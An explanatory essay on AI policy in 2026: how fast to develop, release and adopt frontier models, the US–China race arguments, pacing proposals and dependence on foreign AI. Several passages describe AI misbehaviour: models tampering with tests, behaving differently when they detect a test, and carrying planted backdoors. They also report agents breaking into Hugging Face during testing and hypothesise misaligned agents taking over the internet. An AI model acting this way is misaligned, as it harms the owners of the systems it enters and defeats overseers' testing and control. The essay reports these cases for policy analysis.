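# Moving too fast or too slow on AI: the risks of haste, delay and dependence on foreign-governed systems

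## What can be sped up or slowed, and what dependence means

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) consists of computer models that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming and analysing documents. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models. Governments have to decide how quickly such models should be built, released to the public and put to work. Moving fast can lead to accidents, misuse by criminals or hostile states and, in the worst case researchers discuss, systems that nobody can bring back under control. If governments move slowly, people go without benefits in medicine, science and public services. Countries that build no leading models of their own may also come to rely on systems under another government's authority.

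People debating AI often use "speed" and "dependence" to mean several things each. For example, someone who wants to slow the training of new models may be told that existing models are useful, which can be true but doesn't settle whether to slow the training of new ones.

### Three speeds

*Capability development* is the training and research that make the strongest models stronger. *Release* is making a finished model available to people outside the company that developed it. *Adoption* is the spread of released models into use by people, firms and public services. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category within months.

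A country can build AI much faster than its people adopt it. American companies lead in building models, but the United States ranked 21st in the world for generative AI use in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Only 31.3% of working-age Americans used it, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first. A quarter later, the Emirati figure was 73.3%, the world average was 18.8%, and the United States was still 21st, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish trade-press article on the next edition of the same figures.

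The Emirates pulled ahead in AI adoption by promoting use rather than by building frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which the fifty top-ranked models are all American or Chinese. The Emirati government wants AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to deliver half of federal services within two years and plans to train 80,000 federal employees to work with them, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). In Abu Dhabi, 35,000 government employees already have Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and government schools teach AI from kindergarten onwards.

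Microsoft's figures are fairly rough estimates. They count anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a daily user. Microsoft adjusts anonymised usage data for device market shares, internet access and population, but still misses some newer services. ETN noted that Microsoft expects wider coverage to raise China's rate in particular. Better measurement could easily change the order of countries with similar rates, but it would probably not close a gap of nearly forty points.

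A company can speed up or slow a model's release separately from its development. It can keep a finished model for its own staff, offer it to chosen customers, sell it to everyone or publish the model itself for download. In mid-2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sold its Fable model widely but limited the more specialised Mythos to approved institutions and partners.

A government's control over these speeds depends on where the developers are. The US and Chinese governments can act on all three. Almost every other government can act directly on adoption and on the terms of release within its own borders, but has little influence over how fast the frontier moves.

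Most proposals to slow AI down concern capability development. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing it without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. A *pause* is a halt for a set time or until some condition is met. The two are easy to confuse. Kumari (2026) pointed out in *AI slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explicitly ruled out a halt to training when he called for pacing.

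### Haste and withholding

A government can get any of these speeds wrong in two ways. It can go ahead with something before anyone understands its danger (the error of haste), or hold back something that would have done good (the error of withholding).

The evidence that would tell a government which error it is about to make tends to arrive late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, call this the "evidence dilemma". Rules that a government writes early may turn out not to work and then stay on the books. If it waits for conclusive data, serious harm may come first. (By acting early they mean regulating early, which guards against haste in the sense used above.)

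Haste is usually a more visible error than delay. An accident has a date and known victims, and an inquiry often follows. A treatment that arrives two years late also has victims, but nobody can list them and officials seldom have to answer for them. Some hasty steps also cannot be reversed. Once a developer has published a model for download, as Bengio and colleagues stress, nobody can recall the copies. A government that has waited can still act, although it cannot give back what people lost in the meantime.

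Waiting can also be risky. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) that countries that don't use the best systems become dependent on countries that do, and less able to defend themselves or run their public services. If that is right, a long enough delay would also be hard to reverse.

For a catastrophe that could happen only once, the useful measure is the *hazard*, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened yet. Even a small hazard adds up: at an invented 0.1% a month, the chance of catastrophe over five years is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%. Delaying a dangerous technology by a year makes those five years start later, but it makes them safer only if people use the delay to reduce the hazard.

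### Compute, distillation, misalignment and recursive self-improvement

*Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. It is bulky, expensive and held by few owners, so governments find it easier to control than ideas or software. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal size at the frontier in 2026, at three to five billion dollars. Such a cluster needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The United States and China together control about 90% of the compute behind frontier systems. But better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a country without the largest clusters can still build something like the previous year's model, though it will struggle to match the newest ones.

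*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer asks the "teacher" model a very large number of questions and trains a "student" model to imitate its answers. This does not require access to the teacher's inner workings, so a company that releases a strong model may also help its rivals catch up.

*Misalignment* is a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Developers adjust a model in training until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing its goals directly, and the measure can be a poor stand-in for what they wanted. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. A model may also learn a goal that fits every training example but leads to unintended behavior in a new situation. A misaligned model can be very competent, which makes it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues found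 that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so developers can miss a dangerous ability when they test a model before release.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build its own, stronger successors, so that each gain speeds up the next. A model that writes research code and runs experiments shortens the wait for the next model, which then does the same work better. The loop could run very fast, or it could stall because chips are scarce or experiments take time. A fast loop would leave people less time to notice a danger between one generation of models and the next. The international agreements Amodei has suggested include a limit on the loop's speed.

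### Dependence, layer by layer

*Dependence* is reliance on a system that a foreign government can influence and that the user could not replace quickly at a bearable cost. A ministry that edits its letters with an American chatbot, and could switch to another product next week, uses foreign AI without depending on it. A hospital network that has rebuilt its records and appointments around one foreign provider's model does depend on it. Fast adoption can turn use into dependence without anyone deciding that it should.

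A country can depend on foreign suppliers at several layers of AI, the lowest of which is chips. Nvidia, an American company, has roughly 90% of the AI chip market by Quartz's figure, and its only serious rival is also American. American export controls can therefore limit the supply of chips to many countries. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, for example, was long delayed by American controls on Nvidia chips (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*). Chips that a country already owns normally keep working, so restrictions take effect slowly and hurt most when the country wants to expand or replace its machines.

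Most organisations rent computing power from a cloud company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the large American suppliers. A data centre in the customer's own country can still fall under foreign law, because the CLOUD Act, an American statute, lets American authorities demand data from American providers. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read that promise as an admission that the exposure remains.

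The model is a separate layer. Its developer chooses the training material and the rules for its answers, and those choices affect which languages it handles well and how it deals with contested subjects. Customers of a closed model cannot inspect or retrain it independently.

AI models go out of date, people find flaws in them, and developers release better versions. Even users who have their own copy of the current version depend on the developer to supply any fixes and new versions they need, and on its government to allow it.

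The assessment framework in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) centres on the principle that losing control of a lower layer means losing control of the layers above it. If a country trains its own model, in its own language and on its own data, but runs it on a foreign cloud, it can use the model only while that cloud is available. No country controls every layer. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that even the United States and China need advanced chipmaking equipment or Taiwanese factories. A government therefore has to decide which layers it can accept leaving under foreign control.

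### What a foreign government could do with it

Woodward and Rogoyski take two of the possibilities from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit networks such as the messaging system between banks. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off and watch the traffic passing through. Two more possibilities arise because a model produces text and software as well as carrying data. A government could press a developer to shape the model's answers, for instance on history or the government's own politics. It could also have the developer plant weaknesses, such as making the model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears.

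How many of the four are available to a government depends on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's machines, and users reach it over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, users can download and run on their own machines. Open-weight is a looser term than open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. The table covers what is technically possible, whether or not any government has done it.

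| What a foreign government could do | With a hosted model | With an open-weight model run at home |
|---|---|---|
| Cut access | Yes, within days or faster | Not to the copy the user holds; yes to later versions and new chips |
| Read data | Yes, since every request passes through the provider's machines | No, provided the user's machines send nothing out |
| Shape answers | Yes, and the provider can change them at any time | Yes, but only through training before the download; the user can test and retrain the model |
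| Plant weaknesses | Yes, at any time | Yes, before the download; the weakness stays until the user finds and removes it |

A *cut-off* is the withdrawal of access to a system on which a user relies. It is the quickest of the four to take effect on a hosted model. Foreign customers of Anthropic lost access to its two most advanced models in June 2026, when an American export order led the company to switch them off. A downloaded copy protects against this because a foreign government cannot reach the running system. It offers much less protection against shaped answers and planted weaknesses, because whatever the developer trained into the model comes with the download. Users who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the developer cannot ensure that later fixes reach them.

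The "run at home" condition is also hard to meet. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips working together. Many users will therefore reach such a model through someone else's cloud, which brings back some of the exposure in the table's middle column, though perhaps to a different government. If a Chinese model runs on an American cloud, the Chinese government can't see the user's data, but the US government may be able to demand it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough machines to run them. They estimate that doing this for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing at the frontier.

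### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. A country's *lead* is the number of months by which its best models are ahead of another's. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test by British and American government institutes in July 2026 that gives some idea of the gap in one dangerous skill, hacking. The models had to break through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. With their safeguards switched off, the strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts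 out of ten. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten and was the first open-weight model to do so.

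## The case for moving fast

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for frontier AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The US government disagreed. President Donald Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that month that the country had to stay ahead of China.

Supporters of moving fast make four arguments, often in the same speech. They say that delay deprives people of AI's benefits, that a slower United States would lose its lead, that people learn about AI's dangers by using it, and that rules designed by the leading companies would protect those companies. Each argument depends on a different factual claim, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

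### What people lose by waiting

If AI will bring better medicine, faster growth and cheaper public services, each year of delay deprives people now alive of a year of those benefits, and some will die before the benefits arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk would be worth accepting for an earlier start. Trump talks mostly about growth. He promised never to "stifle" a technology he expects to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

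This argument holds only if slower capability development would postpone the benefits, which is doubtful for many of them. On the day Trump made his promise, his government launched America.gov, a chatbot that may soon let people apply for a first passport without visiting an office. Current models can do that kind of work, so how soon people benefit depends on adoption. The argument is stronger for things that no current model can do, such as finding treatments for diseases where researchers have so far failed.

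### Losing the lead to China

Bessent said on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He meant that even America's large defence budget would not protect it. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he added that the United States cannot pause because China won't. Five days later, Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium, arguing that "China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. They reason that the strongest AI brings military and economic power, that China would keep going while America slowed, and that Chinese dominance would be worse than the accidents speed may cause. Bessent has also argued that the real threat to AI safety is another country setting the global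 standard, which would make moving fast a safety policy.

American officials have had two different reasons for wanting to lead in AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some in the Biden administration feared that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, would gain a lasting advantage, and they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. For David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar", winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". That goal is a reason to sell American chips and models abroad.

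The fear about AGI is justified only if a lead of some months can become permanent. Sacks's goal is a reason for speed only if other countries choose the supplier with the strongest new model, and many may not. Bloomberg mentions worries in Washington about Chinese open-weight models that are nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the price. Both arguments also assume that China would not slow down too, and the evidence on that is disputed.

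On the day of Bessent's speech, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American frontier models. The accusation suggests that Chinese developers badly want to catch up. But if they are catching up partly by distillation (training their models on the outputs of others), faster American releases help them.

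### Finding dangers through use

Johnson wants the country to handle AI as it has handled earlier technologies. People used those, saw what went wrong and fixed it, which taught them much more than waiting would have. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, treats safety as mainly an engineering problem. He told CBS that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", as Hong (2026) reports in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. He says in Business Today's *'If you're not confident... don't release it'* that a company that doubts its product should hold it back, fix it and then carry on. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects customers to enforce this by leaving any developer whose models they can't trust.

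The argument is most convincing for computer security. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software helps the hospital only if its staff can use it before attackers do. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society rejects the idea of a race with China, but he makes a related point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He says a flaw is most dangerous on the first day attackers can exploit it, before anyone has repaired it. Keeping a strong model from defenders leaves the flaw unrepaired when the next person finds it.

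Learning by use works only if early failures are small, visible and repairable, and people repair them faster than new models introduce more. Software flaws often meet those conditions, but a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may not. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. Customers could not have caught that problem because they did not have the model yet. The episode supports learning by building and testing more than learning by wide release. OpenAI later did what Huang recommends when it halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns.

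### Brakes that protect the leaders

Sacks has accused Anthropic since October 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that look like public protection but hamper a company's competitors. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). He said that models would wait in line and China would win.

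David Sacks answered Amodei's call for pacing with "go ahead", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI *are* the frontier, Sacks wrote, and by their own account their lead is growing, so they can slow down without permission, an antitrust exemption or a new regulator. He argued that they also have commercial reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability claims and customers prefer predictable models. Slowing down would earn them goodwill for a later discussion of regulation, but if they didn't, Sacks would conclude that they had wanted the regulation all along.

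The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that a rich company can pay for audits and tests that would put a newcomer out of business. It also questions the independence of METR, an evaluator that says it takes no money from AI companies. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

Huang goes further than Sacks and suspects that the companies calling for new rules really want relief from existing law. He also put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0%. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, thinks his position has hardened, because weeks earlier he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, since a company can lose control of a product without the world ending. But Huang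 has a financial interest in speed, because Nvidia sells more chips when developers build quickly.

Much depends on whether the leading companies can slow down by themselves. In theory they could at any time, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but they are competitors and were both heading for very large stock-market listings. If one slowed alone, the other could take its customers, and the frontier would advance almost as fast. That is why Amodei wants coordination and regulation. Sacks tells the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but objects to suspending antitrust law so that they can "form a cartel". He doesn't explain how they could make a binding agreement without forming one. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

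The prediction about queues may also be wrong. Graylin says China's internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release without slowing the industry much. But those checks cover political messaging as well as safety, so they are a poor guide to how long a serious test for dangerous abilities would take.

After years of covering companies, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. Even if they didn't, a rule that benefits its author can still be needed.

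This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about China. Johnson ruled out a moratorium because of China, but said in the same interview that it would be fine for the frontier companies to slow themselves down. A six-month slowdown reduces the country's lead by the same amount whether the companies choose it or Congress orders it. The best defence of his position is probably that a company can speed up again the next day, while a law takes time to repeal.

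### What the US government has done

Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio introduced *America's AI Action Plan* that July by calling the AI race "America's to win". The plan proposed fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres and more AI in government.

In 2026 the government moved back towards testing. Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

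Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no minimum wait before a public launch, although Mitchell describes the process as a review before release. Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under another clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

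The same order puts learning by use into practice. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and distribute fixes.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary in form, but also as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Graylin thinks it soon became nearly mandatory. He says the export order that led Anthropic to switch off its top two models came within days, and about two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to restrict a new model to government-approved customers. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the White House met the big developers in August to clear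 up the confusion, but it kept the rulebook private, and smaller laboratories were unhappy. If only the companies at the meeting know the rules, the government has created some of the capture that Sacks warns about.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.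 The terms do not limit how fast anyone may develop a model. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken earlier that month, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good.

### Whether there is a race to win

Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", does not define winning. Graylin argues that two countries are in a race only if they have the same goal. According to him, China's "AI Plus" plan aims to get AI into 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within about ten. Transformer notes that the plan never mentions AGI. When Washington offered to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Graylin thinks perform about twice as well as Huawei's, Beijing declined to buy them to protect its own chipmakers. Graylin says a government in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought them.

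Transformer also traces who promoted the idea of a race with China and what they gained. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while winning defence contracts. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. Amodei also promoted the idea of a race when he called for tighter export controls. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is the foundation that The American Conservative links to METR and Anthropic.

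Defenders of the race can answer that a self-interested warning may still be true, and Transformer accepts that some of the people giving it are sincere. China announced in 2017 that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Refusing American chips also makes sense for a country preparing for a long contest with a rival it cannot rely on. And Beijing could change its plans quickly if American models proved to have decisive military value.

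Sacks, at least, has defined winning as having the world run on American technology. That definition weakens the case for speed, because price, reliability and the trust of foreign customers would matter a great deal, while a few months' delay at the frontier may matter little. Such a delay would be decisive mainly if the first country to achieve rapid recursive self-improvement could stay ahead permanently. But in that case developers would also have very little time to notice and correct a misaligned model.

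## The case for slowing the most advanced development

People who want AI capabilities to advance more slowly worry most about recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what to do. Supporters of pacing would let training continue while outsiders monitor it. Others want work on the strongest systems to stop until someone can show that it is safe.

### How the builders joined in

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories paused. In written testimony to the US Senate that July, Amodei (2023) called the long-term risks of AI "at least potentially real", but abstract and distant.

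By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month Anthropic also published a post on recursive self-improvement that left open the option of slowing down, but only if every rival slowed too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismisses this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse.

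On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was one of them. A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes 267 anonymous signatories.

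The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good protection. They are unsure how serious the danger is, but recommend preparing as long as the preparations would have little downside if the fears proved exaggerated.

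A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said the break-in forced the company to pause its training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) dropped the qualifier "if necessary" and called for a slowdown now. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The endorsements committed them to little. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

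### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a serious degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the faults that worry him, and researchers can learn from them.

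He changed his mind about timing for two reasons. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its next generation. He also fears that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

Outsiders have some evidence for the acceleration. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic, reports a November estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up coming from AI doing AI research. The article adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic has called for outside scrutiny, but the redactions keep outsiders from checking one of its main reasons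 for doing so.

His argument about 2023 is right about alignment experiments, but much of what he now proposes did not need strong models. Governments could have begun licensing testers, drafting laws and talking to China three years earlier. His reasoning also supports slowing down as late as is safe, because researchers learn more from each new generation of models. That works only if developers can tell roughly at what point models become dangerous.

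### From three steps to a draft law

The September plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

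In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example in which a developer whose model can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before going further. Companies could also limit training compute or the use of AI in research on new models. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, beginning with narrow agreements such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

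*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned from voluntary coordination to legislation. The table compares Amodei's five principles with what Anthropic had done by itself. It draws mainly on Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and Parekh's *AI* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs |
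| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models; regulators can block release, internal use and training | Paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get employee-like access | Began working with evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A much stronger model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve later ones | Adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with safety work exempt |
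| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed the next model's initial training by at least six weeks, to January |

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would go well beyond the accord the companies signed with Trump in September, because they would be compulsory and would cover models used only within a company. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they follow the new rules.

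The principles will be hard to turn into rules that bind an unwilling company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a different one for its real decisions. The fifth principle may be the hardest to draft, since regulators would need measures of safety and capability that they could compare.

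### Stopping until safety is shown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no company should build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental work. Training gives developers only loose control over a model's goals. They think a system far more capable than people would take the resources people need to live if its goals were even slightly wrong. Developers could not learn from this failure, as engineers normally do, because nobody would survive it. Extra months of testing on weaker models would help little, because the methods would have to work the first time on a system unlike any the developers had tested.

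In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Someone could sign it without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster, because it puts the burden of proof on the developers.

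Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 will not save him. Häggström considers the 14-day wait a much smaller slowdown than that. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the waits would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, though the real delay would be shorter because older models could continue the research.

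Other critics doubt that officials could run such a system. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports their argument and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulation exists.

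Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a halt to AI development: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be safe, or of how he would discover he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined. His answer would be useful because the first reason wouldn't apply to such a pause.

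The two sides differ mostly over how much people can learn from today's models about much stronger ones. If dangerous goals show up early and in mild forms, developers can correct them as they go, and slowing down gives them more chances to do so. If a capable model hides its goals until it can act on them, developers may learn very little from the tests it passes. The Hugging Face incident fits the hopeful view in one respect, since the agents misbehaved before they could do catastrophic harm, but it doesn't show that stronger agents would be equally easy to catch.

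A temporary prohibition could last indefinitely, because scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying stronger models than they have. Its supporters can reply that existing models would give researchers enough to study for years, as Amodei's own description of those models implies.

### Keeping ahead of China while slowing down

In the November essay, Amodei estimated that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they lead Chinese companies by no more than six to twelve months. To preserve that lead, he wants the US government to slow China's progress while American companies slow their own. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), explains how.

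According to the paper, Chinese laboratories have talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up in two ways. They smuggle in American chips or rent them in data centres abroad, which is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. They also distil American models, opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers.

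Anthropic wants the government to close the overseas route, spend more on catching smugglers and restrict chipmaking equipment further. It also wants Congress to state that this kind of distillation is illegal, and it wants American companies to be free to share information about it. It says that with such measures the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

A close race discourages caution. Companies with a rival just behind them may skip safety tests, and governments may avoid regulating. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. By its count, only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. A longer lead would give Americans time to test and, in Anthropic's view, give Washington more influence in talks with Beijing.

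The paper does not show how it reached its figure of 12 to 24 months, and it appeared four months before Amodei called for pacing. Its stated aim is for democracies to lead, and a long lead over China would not by itself make anyone slow down. OpenAI would still be within a few months of Anthropic, and without a rule that binds both, they could use up the whole lead racing each other.

The measures would also hamper some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so the paper is a company's argument for policies that would benefit it. But Anthropic's decision to delay training, partly to protect its weights, fits the strategy well, because a stolen model could quickly erase a lead.

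### A warning from a company selling shares

Outlook India notes that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus to regulators when the September essay appeared. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November.

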